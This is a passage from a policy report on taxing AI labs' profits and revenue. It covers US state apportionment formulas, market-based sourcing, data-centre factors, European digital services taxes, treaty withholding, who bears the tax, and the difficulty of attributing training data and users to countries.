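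Container was an American company. Barclays, a British bank, later argued that California could not apply the worldwide method to a group with a foreign parent. Foreign governments had protested, but the Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 1994, finding that Congress had not forbidden the practice. An American state may therefore use a worldwide formula to tax a foreign multinational, although the federal government defends the arm's-length principle between countries.

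California had already softened its method by then. Companies can choose a "water's-edge" calculation, which leaves out most foreign subsidiaries. A company incorporated abroad is included if the US shares of its property, payroll and sales average at least 20%, according to an EY (2026) note on a bill that would change this test. The water's-edge option makes transfer pricing matter again, because profit that an American lab reports in an Irish subsidiary can stay out of the calculation. Schultz and Cobham report that California and other states are again considering worldwide taxation.

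### The switch to sales alone

After *Moorman*, states were free to change their weights, and most reduced those on property and payroll. California weighted property, payroll and sales equally until 1992, then gave sales half the weight. It made a sales-only formula optional in 2011 and compulsory in 2013. For 2026, the Tax Foundation, a tax research group, counts 38 jurisdictions that mainly use sales alone, including the District of Columbia. Two give sales half the weight and six still use three equal factors. Kansas was one of the six, but KPMG (2025) lists it among the states that joined the move to sales alone that year.

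States moved from weighting property, payroll and sales equally to using sales alone to attract employers. Suppose a manufacturer earns $1bn and has half its property and payroll in one state but only a tenth of its sales. With three equal factors, the state taxes $367m of the profit. With sales alone it taxes $100m, and the company can build another factory there without raising the share of its profit that the state taxes. For a company with the same profit and sales but no property or staff in the state, taxable profit there rises from $33m to $100m.

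Companies pressed for such changes. Massachusetts adopted its sales-only formula after Raytheon, the defence manufacturer, threatened to cut jobs in the state, according to ITEP, an American tax policy institute. ITEP also notes that a state may gain or lose revenue, depending on whether companies mostly produce or sell there. With the model company, Home would lose $3.67bn of taxable profit by moving from three equal factors to sales alone, but its tax on the company would no longer rise when the company hired more researchers there.

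A formula based only on sales can also produce odd results. Florida asked the Supreme Court to block a California rule that leaves large, occasional sales out of the formula. Suppose a company has $1bn of ordinary sales, $100m of them in California, and sells a Florida factory for another $1bn. California's share of the company's profit, including the profit on the factory, is 5% if every sale counts and 10% if the factory sale is left out. The court declined to hear the case in June 2026, with two justices dissenting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Stays Out of Florida’s Tax Dispute With California* (2026).

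The Florida Attorney General had also called the sales-only factor a "tariff on goods manufactured in other States", a weak comparison because a Californian manufacturer also pays tax on its Californian sales. Florida had a stronger argument against the special rule, which can assign profit to California when the sale and the factory were both elsewhere.

In another case, the meat producer Smithfield persuaded a Los Angeles court that sales alone did not fairly reflect how it earned its income. The sales formula left out 40,000 employees and 30 processing plants outside California, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The court let Smithfield use three factors for this reason, and also because the company qualified as an agricultural business. Bloomberg Law's *Smithfield Scores Preferred California Income Tax Treatment* (2026) reported that Smithfield calculated its 2014 tax would fall by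 about $940,000. The court has since made its decision final, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

A lab could try the same argument. Its researchers and data centres may be far from its customers, and a country with a similar exception in its tax law might have to argue in court about whether the profit came from those researchers and data centres. An exception protects companies from absurd results, but it also brings back some of the disputes that a formula should prevent. Companies have little reason to ask for one unless it lowers their tax.

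### Where a service counts as sold

Sourcing rules matter even more when sales are the only factor. Goods are fairly easy, since most states count a sale where the buyer receives the goods. Under the 1957 model law, however, a sale of services counted where the seller did the work. If the seller worked in more than one state, the whole sale counted in the state where it incurred the largest part of the cost. The Tax Adviser's *Apportionment Using Market-Based Sourcing Rules* (2012) describes this method, called cost of performance.

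Under the cost-of-performance rule, the sales factor mostly measures production again. The model company does most of its work in Home, so all $100bn of its sales could count there, and a sales-only formula would then give Home the whole $20bn profit instead of $8bn. The rule could also give odd results for AI, because computing is a large part of the cost of answering a customer's request. If a lab ran its own servers in Host, Host might claim the sales that those servers handled.

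Most states have moved to market-based sourcing, which counts a service where the customer is. The Multistate Tax Commission, through which states coordinate their tax rules, rewrote the model law in 2014 to count services where the seller delivers them, according to the accounting firm Meaden & Moore. Arkansas and Kansas switched to market-based sourcing in 2025, KPMG reported. Some states still count a service where the work takes place. If a Texas company does all its work in Texas for an Oklahoma customer, both states count the sale, according to REDW, another accounting firm. Work done in Oklahoma for a Texas customer could also count in neither state.

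AI subscriptions generally fall under the ordinary rules for software and services. A state may treat software used online as a service or as a licence to use intangible property, and the category can affect where the sale counts. The rules for software are still developing. Arvold and Santoro (2026), in *Quarterly State Income Tax Roundup*, list a Wisconsin decision on the question from the last quarter of 2025.

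Many states assign the sale of a service to the place where the customer receives the benefit. Georgia counts the whole sale if the customer receives all the benefit there, and only the part received there otherwise, according to a comparison of state rules by California's income tax agency, the Franchise Tax Board. If a New York firm pays $1m for AI subscriptions and a fifth of its users work in Georgia, Georgia would count $200,000. A state that relied on the billing address would count the whole $1m, so the two states together would count $1.2m.

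The benefit is harder to locate when the customer builds its own product on the model. If a software company in Ohio pays a lab for access and sells an AI assistant to hospitals in ten states, the benefit could be in Ohio or where the hospitals are. The sourcing rules for Amount A have separate provisions for such cases, but a state auditor may have only the words "benefit received" to go on. In a tax newsletter, Sutton and Menter (2026) warn that auditors are likely to challenge a company that relies on billing addresses. Delpeuch and colleagues write that few companies' accounts consistently record where customers are, especially for digital services, although VAT records could help.

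### How companies and jobs responded

A weight on payroll gives a company a reason to hire elsewhere, since each new employee raises the share of profit that the state can tax. In *Coveting thy neighbor's manufacturing*, Goolsbee and Maydew (2000) tested this with state data from 1978 to 1994, when many states were changing their formulas. They estimated that an average state that cut its payroll weight from a third to a quarter raised its manufacturing employment by about 3%. They concluded that every job gained this way came from another state, leaving the national total unchanged, and suggested that the federal government should set the formula.

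Business groups used the first half of that result. The Business Council's *Single-sales factor helps states in jobs race, studies find* reported that the change could bring New York 22,000 manufacturing jobs and 144,000 other jobs, and the council made it its top legislative priority. A state's lawmakers had little reason to care that the jobs would come from other states.

The estimate has not held up well. *A Replication of "Coveting Thy Neighbor's Manufacturing"* (Merriman 2015) reproduced the 3% figure but found that it depended on fairly arbitrary choices about which data to include. The effect was no longer statistically significant in the model Merriman considered better. It also disappeared after allowing for the dependence between one state's results in different years, which is now standard practice. More recent data gave similar results.

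*The U.S. State Experience Under Formulary Apportionment* (Clausing, 2016) also found that economic activity, measured by employment, investment and sales, was not sensitive to changes in state tax policy from 1986 to 2012. Clausing had earlier helped to propose dividing multinationals' profits by sales alone. An earlier version of the paper reported that the states' policy choices had important effects on tax revenue. If this is right, a formula could divide profit between countries without driving away much economic activity.

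Giroud and Rauh had much more detailed data, covering the individual workplaces of American companies that had at least 100 employees and operated in two or more states between 1977 and 2011. State corporate tax applies to ordinary corporations but not to partnerships and similar businesses, whose owners pay personal income tax instead. Giroud and Rauh could therefore compare how the two kinds of business in the same state responded when the corporate rate changed. A rise of one percentage point cut the number of a corporation's workplaces in the state by about 0.5%, while partnerships did not respond. About half of the lost activity moved to other states where the company operated.

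The response was much smaller in states that used sales alone:

| Effect of a one-point rise in the corporate tax rate | Sales weighted one third | Sales alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workplaces | −0.67% | −0.21% |
| Employees per workplace | −0.51% | −0.16% |

Counting only sales removed about two-thirds of the effect. Giroud and Rauh could not see where each company's customers were, so the comparison assumes that companies sell much of their output outside the state. Their study is still the best of these because it follows the same companies over time and has a comparison group that the tax did not affect. It suggests a real but modest response. The effects were larger for multinationals and for industries that can easily move or sell their products far away.

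*On the Effectiveness of Single Sales Factors for State Taxation* examines five states that switched to a formula based on sales alone and reports that total employment rose. Local firms added jobs but firms from other states cut them, as one would expect when the change lowers tax for local firms and raises it for the others. A foreign lab with a small sales team in a market country would be in the position of the out-of-state firms.

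The American evidence comes from states that could each choose their own weights. Canada's provinces share one formula, so a province cannot offer companies a lower payroll weight than its neighbours. A worldwide formula with fixed weights would be closer to the Canadian system, but countries could still compete by cutting their tax rates.

### A data-centre factor as a tax on data centres

Goolsbee and Maydew's reasoning about payroll also applies to computing power. If a formula counts data centres, each new one moves some of the group's worldwide profit to the country that hosts it. The extra tax on one more dollar of data centre in country *c* is approximately

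*w* × (*P* ÷ *K*) × (*t*(*c*) − *t*(average))

where *w* is the weight on data centres, *P* is the group's profit, *K* is the value of all its data centres, *t*(*c*) is the country's tax rate, and *t*(average) is the average rate across the places where the group already has data centres. The factor acts as a tax on building in a country with an above-average rate and as a subsidy for building in one with a below-average rate.

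Suppose the model company's data centres are worth $100bn and count for a third of the formula, and Host taxes profit at 30% while the other countries charge 20%. If the company's profit stayed at $20bn, a new $10bn data centre would raise its total tax by about $39m a year if built in Host and lower it by about $21m if built in Home. The company would therefore pay about $61m a year more in tax by choosing Host. If the site drew 200 megawatts all year, the extra tax would equal about 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly three times Virginia's new electricity tax on data centres.

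Building in a country with no profit tax would be even more attractive, saving the company about $142m a year, because a larger part of its worldwide profit would go untaxed. Under the present rules, companies shift profit to tax havens mostly on paper, but a data-centre factor would give them a reason to put real machines there. The haven would need enough electricity to run the machines, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

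Giroud and Rauh's results suggest that AI companies would respond more than most, because a data centre can serve customers far away and most labs operate in many countries. But a finished data centre is hard to move, and the supply of power and chips may matter more than tax when a lab chooses where to build. The effect would also depend on profit. A lab that made no profit would owe nothing on its data centres, while one that earned $40bn would pay twice as much on the same buildings as the model company does.

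Virginia leaves data centres out of its profit formula for some companies in order to attract them. Its general formula, in the Code of Virginia's *§ 58.1-408. What income apportioned and how* (2018), adds the property share, the payroll share and twice the sales share, then divides by four. But the Code of Virginia's *§ 58.1-422.2. Apportionment; taxpayers with enterprise data center operations* applies to companies that agree to invest at least $150m in a data centre there. Once the state certifies the investment, it apportions the company's profit by sales alone. The law's stated reason is that "states often compete for quality data centers".

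The concession can be large. Suppose a company with $20bn of profit has 20% of its property, 2% of its payroll and 3% of its sales in Virginia. The general formula would assign the state 7% of the profit, or $1.4bn, while the special rule, which counts only sales, would assign it $600m. At the state's 6% tax rate, Virginia would collect $36m under the special rule instead of $84m. If the company then expanded its data centres until Virginia had 30% of its property, the state would collect another $30m a year under the general formula but no additional tax under the special rule.

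The rule covers only companies that develop and own a data centre and run it mainly for themselves, so a lab that rents from a cloud provider would not qualify. Virginia has offered a similar deal to some property data firms. If they invest and create jobs in the state, they can count their services where customers benefit, according to Virginia's tax department.

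## The case for taxing revenue at source

A single formula works only if countries agree on the factors, the weights and the definition of worldwide profit, but a country can tax a lab's local revenue without such an agreement. It needs to know only what the lab sold there, which its VAT records may already largely show, and does not have to see the group's accounts or value the model. Governments also designed digital services taxes (DSTs) to fall outside the income tax so that tax treaties would not block them.

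A revenue tax would also raise money earlier than Amount A. The growing lab in the Amount A example lost money for three years and entered Amount A only in year 6. If 60% of its sales were abroad and every country there charged 3%, the lab would pay €864m in the three loss-making years and about €3.7bn by the end of year 5. But its profits over those five years, after losses, were only €11bn, so the tax would take about a third of them.

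### Digital services taxes in late 2026

Ten European countries, including Turkey, have introduced a tax of this kind, according to the Tax Foundation's April 2026 list. Denmark, Poland and Portugal tax only streaming or video services, and Hungary has permanently cut its rate to zero. The table shows the main taxes on large digital companies, combining the Tax Foundation's list with revenue figures from *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) by CCIA, a technology industry lobby group.

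| Country | Rate | What it covers | Minimum revenue, worldwide and local | Raised in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2% | Search engines, social networks, online marketplaces | £500m and £25m | $1.25bn |
| France | 3% | Platforms that connect users, targeted advertising | €750m and €25m | $875m |
| Italy | 3% | Advertising, platforms that connect users, user data | €750m and none | $720m |
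| Spain | 3% | Advertising, platforms that connect users, user data | €750m and €3m | $463m |
| Austria | 5% | Online advertising | €750m and €25m | $155m |
| Turkey | 5%, falling to 2.5% in 2027 | Advertising, sales of online content, paid services on social media | €750m and 20m lira | No figure in the tally |

The French figure is a budget estimate. The five amounts add up to about $3.5bn, slightly less than CCIA's total of $3.6bn and more than double the $1.6bn the same countries raised in 2021.

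On 21 November 2026 António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed a 3% levy to help pay for the EU's 2028–2034 budget. It would apply to companies with more than €750m of worldwide turnover and more than €50m of digital revenue in the EU, and it would cover online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data. The European Commission expects it to raise about €5.9bn a year (Stanciuc, 2026, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposes the levy, estimates €35bn over seven years, or €5bn a year.

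The money would go to the EU rather than to national treasuries, and companies would still owe the national taxes. An advertising business with €100m of revenue in France would owe €3m to France and €3m to the EU. The combined rate of 6% is what France alone would have charged under a budget bill that its National Assembly rejected in November 2025.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said after a summit in late November that the EU's proposed digital levy had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). But governments never agreed on a similar 2018 plan, and President Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that tax American technology companies. The levy still needs a directive, which Costa's plan would bring back to EU ministers in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed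 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026).

### Whether these taxes reach AI revenue

Governments wrote these laws for search engines, social networks and marketplaces, so most of what AI labs sell probably falls outside them. According to the Tax Foundation, one of the French tax's two main categories is digital intermediation, which means providing an interface through which users can contact and interact with one another. Chatbot subscribers interact with a model, not with other users, so their subscriptions do not seem to qualify, and neither do firms' payments for access to a model. A commission on a purchase could qualify if the chatbot put the buyer in touch with the seller.

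The other French category is advertising that uses data about users to decide what to show them. Advertisements that a chatbot selects based on a person's conversations would probably count, but ones it shows to everybody probably would not.

The French threshold counts only worldwide revenue from taxable services. Suppose a lab earns €20bn worldwide, of which €600m comes from targeted advertisements and nearly all the rest from subscriptions and model access. It would not owe the French tax, even if €100m of the advertising revenue came from France. The proposed EU levy, as Stanciuc describes it, applies its €750m threshold to total turnover, so the same lab would owe €7.5m if it had €250m of advertising revenue in the EU. Neither tax would apply to its subscriptions.

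Britain's 2% tax covers revenue from social networks, online marketplaces and search engines. An ordinary chatbot subscription does not pay for a social network or a marketplace, but a chatbot that looks up web pages and summarises them does much of what a search engine does. If the tax authority treated it as a search engine, its British advertising revenue could be taxed, and the authority might also have to decide how much of a subscription paid for searching. There is less doubt about Alphabet, because advertisements beside AI-written answers in Google's results still earn revenue for a search engine.

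Turkey's categories are the widest of the three, and an AI subscription could plausibly count as a sale of online content. Elsewhere, a country that wanted to tax AI subscriptions would need to add a category to its law, covering either chatbots alone or other online software as well.

### Rent that belongs to a place

HM Treasury defends Britain's digital services tax (DST) by pointing to the value that users create. The legal scholar Wei Cui instead defends a DST as a rough tax on location-specific rent, which a company can earn only by operating in a particular place. The standard example is an oilfield. The company cannot move the field, so a government can tax the rent without driving the business away.

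Cui argues that digital platforms earn a similar rent from the users in each country. Once a company has built a search engine, offering it in France costs little more, so most of what it earns there is profit that it could not have earned without French users. Revenue is therefore a reasonable stand-in for local profit. Similarly, many governments set oil royalties as a share of the oil's value because output is easier to check than costs.

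This partly answers the example of the French winemaker. A winemaker who sells a bottle in New York has one fewer to sell in Tokyo, so the winemaker could have earned much of the profit on it elsewhere. But a search engine can serve France without having less to offer Japan.

The argument is weaker for AI models, because each answer uses chips and electricity. Suppose a search engine spends 10 cents, and a chatbot 50 cents, to serve customers who bring in $1. A 3% revenue tax takes 3.3% of what the search engine has left and 6% of what the chatbot has left. While chips are scarce, a lab that serves French customers also has less capacity for everyone else, which puts it closer to the winemaker's position. Cui's case for taxing AI revenue would be stronger if computing became cheap and plentiful.

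Research costs are a further difficulty. Once a model has been developed, they don't affect whether selling it in France is profitable, so a tax on rent can exclude them. But investors decide whether to fund the next model based on how much they expect to keep. If every country taxed local revenue without allowing for research costs, the combined tax could discourage some of that investment.

### Withholding under existing treaties

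Christians and Magalhães also want market countries to tax data-driven companies, but through withholding taxes, an old way of taxing foreigners who have no local presence. Governments kept digital services taxes outside the income tax, which avoided an argument about treaties but made it easier for the United States to attack them as unfair trade measures. Trade and investment agreements usually respect taxes that a country charges under its general income tax.

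Treaties let a source country tax business profit only if the company has a permanent establishment there. But Christians and Magalhães argue that the treaty article on business profits gives way to the articles on particular kinds of income, such as royalties. If a payment fits both descriptions, they say, the source country may rely on the more specific one. An Australian court accepted a version of this argument in a case about the Indian company Tech Mahindra, letting Australia tax payments as royalties although they had no connection to the company's permanent establishment there.

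Christians and Magalhães suggest several categories that could include data-related payments. One is royalties, which many treaties define to include payments for "information concerning industrial, commercial or scientific experience". Christians and Magalhães would treat what users do on a platform as commercial experience. This could work for a company that sells user data, but it fits a chatbot badly, because the subscriber is paying for answers and any experience transferred goes from the subscriber to the lab.

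A country could also rely on the article on "other income" in treaties that follow the United Nations model. Brazil used it from 2000 to tax payments for foreign technical services, and its courts accepted this for some years. In 2012 its Superior Court of Justice ruled that the payments were business profit under Brazil's own law. Christians and Magalhães conclude that a country relying on this article would probably have to change its statutes first.

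AI fits best under technical services, which a newer article of the UN model tax treaty lets source countries tax. Of Brazil's 33 tax treaties, 28 mention technical services. Brazil's regulations define these to include services from "automated structures with clear technological content", which fairly describes paid access to an AI model. The UN model treaty now also has an article on automated digital services, but it applies only between countries that agree to include it.

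Christians and Magalhães defend these readings by arguing that the treaties' drafters assumed a company needed a physical presence to do much business in a country. Where that assumption fails, they say, a court should read the treaty in light of its purpose. Some courts might agree, but others might say, as Plowgian and colleagues do about know-how, that a customer who only uses software has bought a service, and that governments should renegotiate a treaty they no longer like.

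A firm can withhold tax from its payments to a lab, but a person who pays for a chatbot by card cannot easily do this, so the bank or card company would have to withhold it.

### Why the United States often gives no credit

A company minds a foreign tax much less if its residence country credits it against the tax owed there. Many countries credit foreign withholding taxes even without a treaty, which is one advantage of the plan by Christians and Magalhães. But according to *AI Makes Tracking Foreign Digital Taxes Harder. Here’s What to Do* (2026), a Bloomberg Tax commentary by an accountant at Aprio, the United States gives no credit for a tax whose only link with the foreign country is the customers or users there. A digital services tax clearly fails this test, and a withholding tax on a lab with no other presence in the country could fail it too.

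Current American regulations base the credit for foreign tax on where the company carries on the activities that produce the income. If a French subsidiary of an American group pays French tax on income from its software and then moves the research behind the software to India, the United States could come to regard the French tax as a charge on access to French customers and refuse the credit. For now, a notice from the American tax authority lets companies use older, more generous rules. Those rules help if customers use the technology in France, but they do not allow a credit for a tax on market presence alone.

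By refusing the credit, Home protects most of its own revenue, but its company pays tax twice on some of its income. If Market charged the model company $1.35bn and Home gave a full credit, Home would lose $1.35bn of revenue and the company would be no worse off. If Home taxed profits at 21% and only let the company deduct Market's tax as a cost, Home would lose about $284m and the company would bear the other $1.07bn.

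### A simulated economy that imports its AI

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the computer scientist Wossnig (2026) asks which taxes a country could use if foreign companies owned the AI its economy ran on. The simulation has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. Robots gradually take over routine work and AI takes over office work. Businesses pay the AI's foreign owner a markup as a licence fee, set at a quarter of the value that AI and office workers produce together. The fee comes to about 13% of the country's output.

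Wossnig then adds one tax at a time and compares the results once the economy has settled.

| Policy | Tax raised (% of output) | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the licence fee | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| No tax on the fee, with most AI servers abroad | 0 | 69% |

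Corporate tax raises almost nothing, because businesses deduct the licence fee as a cost and competition removes the profit they would otherwise make on their machines. The robot tax falls only on the hardware, which earns an ordinary return. The levy and the withholding tax fall on the fee or on the revenue that pays for it. Foreign ownership grows because the AI company uses its income to buy local assets, so a tax that leaves the company less to spend slows that growth.

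Much of this follows from how Wossnig builds the model. If a fee is deductible and all other profit disappears, there is no profit left to tax. The levy raises 3.7% of output wherever the servers are because Wossnig defines it as a charge on value that arises in the country. It could still be affected if the company booked its income elsewhere. When Wossnig makes this easier for the owner, revenue from a combination of taxes falls from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%. A real levy would therefore need rules to stop companies booking local sales in other countries.

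The paper's claim that taxes on computing also miss the rent is less well supported. Wossnig tests the effect of server location, but the model has no tokens and no separate cost of computing, so it cannot test a tax on either. The case against a token tax is instead an informal argument about falling prices. Wossnig cites an estimate that the price of a token has been falling about two-hundredfold a year. If a million tokens cost $10 and the tax on them is 3 cents, the rate is 0.3%. After a two-hundredfold fall, the price is 5 cents and the same 3-cent tax is a rate of 60%, whereas a tax on revenue stays at the same percentage.

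The markup is also an assumption. Wossnig notes that the labs are losing money and calls the rent prospective. The ranking of the taxes stays the same when the markup varies between 10% and 40%, but if competition removes the markup, there is no rent to tax. The ownership figures depend on the owner reinvesting its income locally. If it took all the income home as goods, it would end up owning none of the country's capital. In a version of the model where the owner supplies less AI when taxes rise, output settles at about four-fifths of its untaxed level, though revenue still increases with the tax rate.

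The rates should also be read with caution because the 10% levy falls on AI's contribution to output, while a 3% digital services tax falls on sales, and treaties usually cap withholding on licence fees well below 30%. The simulation supports the conclusion that if a foreign company earns a large and lasting markup and takes it home as a deductible fee, a tax on local revenue or on the fee reaches that markup, but a tax on local profit does not.

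### Who ends up paying

The case for a digital services tax (DST) is weaker if the lab adds the tax to its prices. The Tax Foundation compares a DST to an excise tax, like those on petrol or cigarettes, which sellers largely pass on to customers. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* suggests that companies may bear more of the tax, because serving another customer costs a digital platform little.

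The reason is easiest to see with a single seller that sets its own price. If a customer costs *c* to serve and the tax rate on revenue is *t*, the seller chooses the price it would have chosen without the tax if its cost had been

*c* ÷ (1 − *t*)

When *c* is zero, the tax does not change this cost, so the price that brings in the most revenue stays the same and the company bears the whole tax. When *c* is $10 a month and the tax is 3%, the cost rises to about $10.31. With a straight-line demand curve, the seller would add half of the increase, or about 15 cents, to its price. The tax on a $20 subscription is about 60 cents, so the company would bear roughly three-quarters of it. Computing costs therefore make an AI company more likely than a social network to raise its prices in response to the tax.

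Competition can affect how much of a revenue tax AI labs pass on to customers. If several labs sell at little more than cost and all of them owe the tax, their prices will probably rise by most of it. If some rivals are too small to owe it, or if customers can run a free model on their own machines, the taxed labs have less room to raise prices.

The evidence on who bears the cost of existing DSTs is mixed. Google adds a fee to advertisers' bills that matches the tax rate, 2% for advertisements shown in Britain and 5% for those shown in Austria. Amazon raised its fees for British marketplace sellers by 2% after the tax began. Stanciuc quotes the head of CCIA's European arm as saying that European sellers, app developers and advertisers pay for the taxes. Yet four months earlier CCIA had written that the costs were "overwhelmingly borne by U.S. companies". These claims conflict, because companies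 that owe the tax but recover it from their customers do not lose the money they recover.

A company that adds the tax to its bills as a separate line may still bear most of it. Google sells search advertisements by auction, so an advertiser who will pay £1 for a click, and knows that Google will add 2%, can bid 98p. Google then receives less. Amazon's sellers cannot bid down a fixed fee, so they have to accept a smaller profit, raise their own prices or leave. Amazon's fee increase is therefore better evidence that customers pay the tax.

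If Market's customers paid all of a tax on AI subscriptions, Market would be raising money from its own residents, much as it does with VAT, and taxing little or none of the foreign company's profit. Businesses would be worse off than under VAT, because they can normally reclaim VAT on purchases but could not reclaim a DST included in the price.

### What the model company would owe

Suppose Market, Host and Populous each charge a 3% tax on everything the model company sells to their residents, including subscriptions and model access, and the company does not change its prices. The table shows how much tax each country would collect and how much profit it would have to tax at 25% to raise the same amount. The last two columns show the profit that Amount A and a sales-only formula would assign to each country.

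| $bn | Tax at 3% of sales | Taxable profit that would raise the same | Amount A | Sales-only formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1.35 | 5.4 | 1.125 | 9.0 |
| Host | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 1.0 |
| Populous | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

The revenue tax is worth almost five times as much as Amount A to each of the three countries. Market and Host could also keep taxing the routine profit they tax now, whereas a sales-only formula would replace that tax.

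Whether a tax on revenue raises more than a tax on profit depends on the company's margin. A 3% tax on sales raises the same as a 25% tax on profit when profit is 12% of sales. At the model company's 20% margin, a sales-only formula for dividing profit raises more than the revenue tax. On $100bn of sales, Amount A would raise more than the revenue tax only if annual profit passed $58bn. A country would do better with a tax on revenue if it expects labs to have thin margins for years, and with a share of profits if it expects those profits to be very large.

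In a year when the company made no profit, Amount A and the sales-only formula would raise nothing, but the company would still owe the three countries $1.8bn in revenue tax. If it lost $5bn, the tax would increase the loss to $6.8bn. Britain's DST is gentler, because a company with a low margin on the covered service can choose a charge that falls with the margin and is zero if it makes a loss. But the tax authority then has to check costs as well as sales, which is extra work that a revenue tax otherwise avoids.

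## Whether data, users and computing power can be counted by country

A tax on local revenue requires only a lab's sales figure for the country, but a formula requires the country's share of a worldwide total. To check that Populous supplied 20% of the model company's training text, an auditor there would have to know how much text came from Populous and how much came from everywhere else, and usually only the company could supply the second number.

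AI labs publish little of the information an auditor would want. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities grade AI developers on how much they disclose, reported an average score of 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use the models after release. A tax authority can demand unpublished records, but nobody records which country each training text came from.

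### Where a text comes from

Developers have sometimes published the mix of languages in their training data. OpenAI reported in 2020 that 93% of the words in GPT-3's training data were English. Meta reported in 2023 that about 90% of Llama 2's training data was English, and that German, the next most common identified language, made up 0.17%. Meta's software could not identify the language of another 8%, partly because some of it was computer code.

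These figures are a poor guide to which countries text comes from, because Indians, Nigerians and Americans all write in English. In a 2021 audit of C4, a public collection of English web pages that Google built for training models, Dodge and colleagues looked up server locations for a sample of the pages and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, though both have very large English-speaking populations. People there certainly write less online than Americans do, but many of their websites are also hosted abroad, and the audit could not separate the two effects. The largest single site in the collection was Google's patent search, which includes machine translations of patents filed in other languages, so a count by web domain would treat a Japanese engineer's patent as American text.

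Suppose a Kenyan nurse living in London posts advice in English on an American forum hosted in Ireland. The post could be credited to Kenya, Britain, the United States or Ireland. English is used in dozens of countries, and a .com address doesn't indicate any particular one. An auditor could confirm the locations of the server and the forum's owner fairly easily, but these have the weakest connection to the person who wrote the text. The author's country matters most to the argument for crediting training data, and it is the one a lab is least likely to know.

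The most thorough work on the origins of datasets comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. Its paper *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) traced almost 4,000 public datasets in 608 languages. Organisations in North America and Europe made the datasets containing about 93% of the text, while organisations in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2%. Each dataset is counted under the country of the organisation that assembled it, so a Swahili collection from an American university counts as American. The group's earlier audit of more than 1,800 text datasets also found that popular hosting sites left out the licence for over 70% of them. If licences are missing that often, the author's country will be missing even more often.

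Disclosure laws make it only slightly easier to count training data by country. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary includes a list of the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text they supplied. An auditor could pick out addresses ending in .fr or .ke, but the list omits the other 90% of domains, gives no token count for each one, and doesn't show which country a .com address belongs to. It also doesn't cover synthetic text, which a developer generates with another model.

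A country's share of the training data depends on how the data is counted. Labs filter their text, delete duplicates and use some sources more often than others in training. Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the text that OpenAI assembled for GPT-3 but 3% of the text used in training, because OpenAI repeated it. A country would therefore get five times as much credit for its Wikipedia text if the count were based on the text used in training rather than the text assembled.

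Data that labs buy is easier to assign to a country. If a lab licenses a newspaper's archive or hires a company to rate answers, the contract names a seller in a known country. A tax authority could therefore check these purchases, but countries can already tax most of them. It could not check the much larger amount of data that labs collect for free.

### What a text is worth to a model

Even a perfect count of tokens would not measure each country's contribution, because the second million pages on a subject usually improve a model less than the first million. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) instead divides credit among sources of training data by the Shapley value, the rule that Richter uses for cooperating countries.

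Suppose a model trained only on English text is worth 80, one trained only on text in another language is worth 20, and one trained on both is worth 90. If English comes first, it adds 80 and the other language adds 10. If the other language comes first, it adds 20 and English adds 70. The two orders count equally:

credit for English = (80 + 70) ÷ 2 = 75

credit for the other language = (20 + 10) ÷ 2 = 15

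The credits add up to 90 and do not depend on how many tokens each language has. If English supplied 95% of the tokens, the other language would get 5% of the credit by token count but about 17% by Shapley value. The Shapley value is therefore attractive to countries whose languages are scarce online.

This method also creates two disputes, one of which is over what "worth" means. If the scores came from a test in the other language, they might be 30 for English alone, 60 for the other language alone and 80 for both, and the credits would be 25 and 55. Revenue would be a more natural measure for a tax, but nobody knows what a model would have earned if the lab had trained it without any English text.

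The other dispute is over how to group the sources. Suppose two countries share the second language and have equally useful text, so that having both is no better than having one. If they count as two sources, English gets 73.3 and they get 8.3 each, or 16.7 together, instead of the 15 they would get as one source. A group of countries could therefore gain credit by splitting its text into more parts.

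The calculation is also far too expensive to do exactly, because it needs a separate model for every combination of sources, or 2ⁿ − 1 models for *n* sources. That is seven models for three sources and 1,048,575 for 20 countries. A single training run of a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Researchers have found approximations that need less computation. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), Wang and colleagues estimate the credits during a single training run by tracking how each batch of text changes the model's performance on a chosen test. They demonstrated the method on GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. A related technique, influence functions, estimates how much an answer would change if a given passage had more weight in training. Anthropic researchers applied it in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that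 a model learns, but to save computation they compared each answer with only part of the training text.

Dividing credit by how much each training passage influences a model's answers could leave little for a country whose writers supplied the relevant facts. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for LLM Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) traced the answers of an eight-billion-parameter model through 160 billion tokens of training text. The passages with the most influence on a correct answer often did not contain the fact in question, and an older keyword search was better at finding the passages that did.

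Attribution methods can help a developer decide which of two datasets improves a model on a given test, but they cannot yet divide a frontier model's profit among 200 countries in a way that an outsider could check. To repeat the calculation, an auditor would need the model, all its training text and a great deal of computing power, and would still have to accept the company's choice of test.

### Counting users

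Some user numbers, at least, are available. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI researchers and academic economists, reports that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and that adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said India had 100 million weekly users, about a ninth of the worldwide total at the time.

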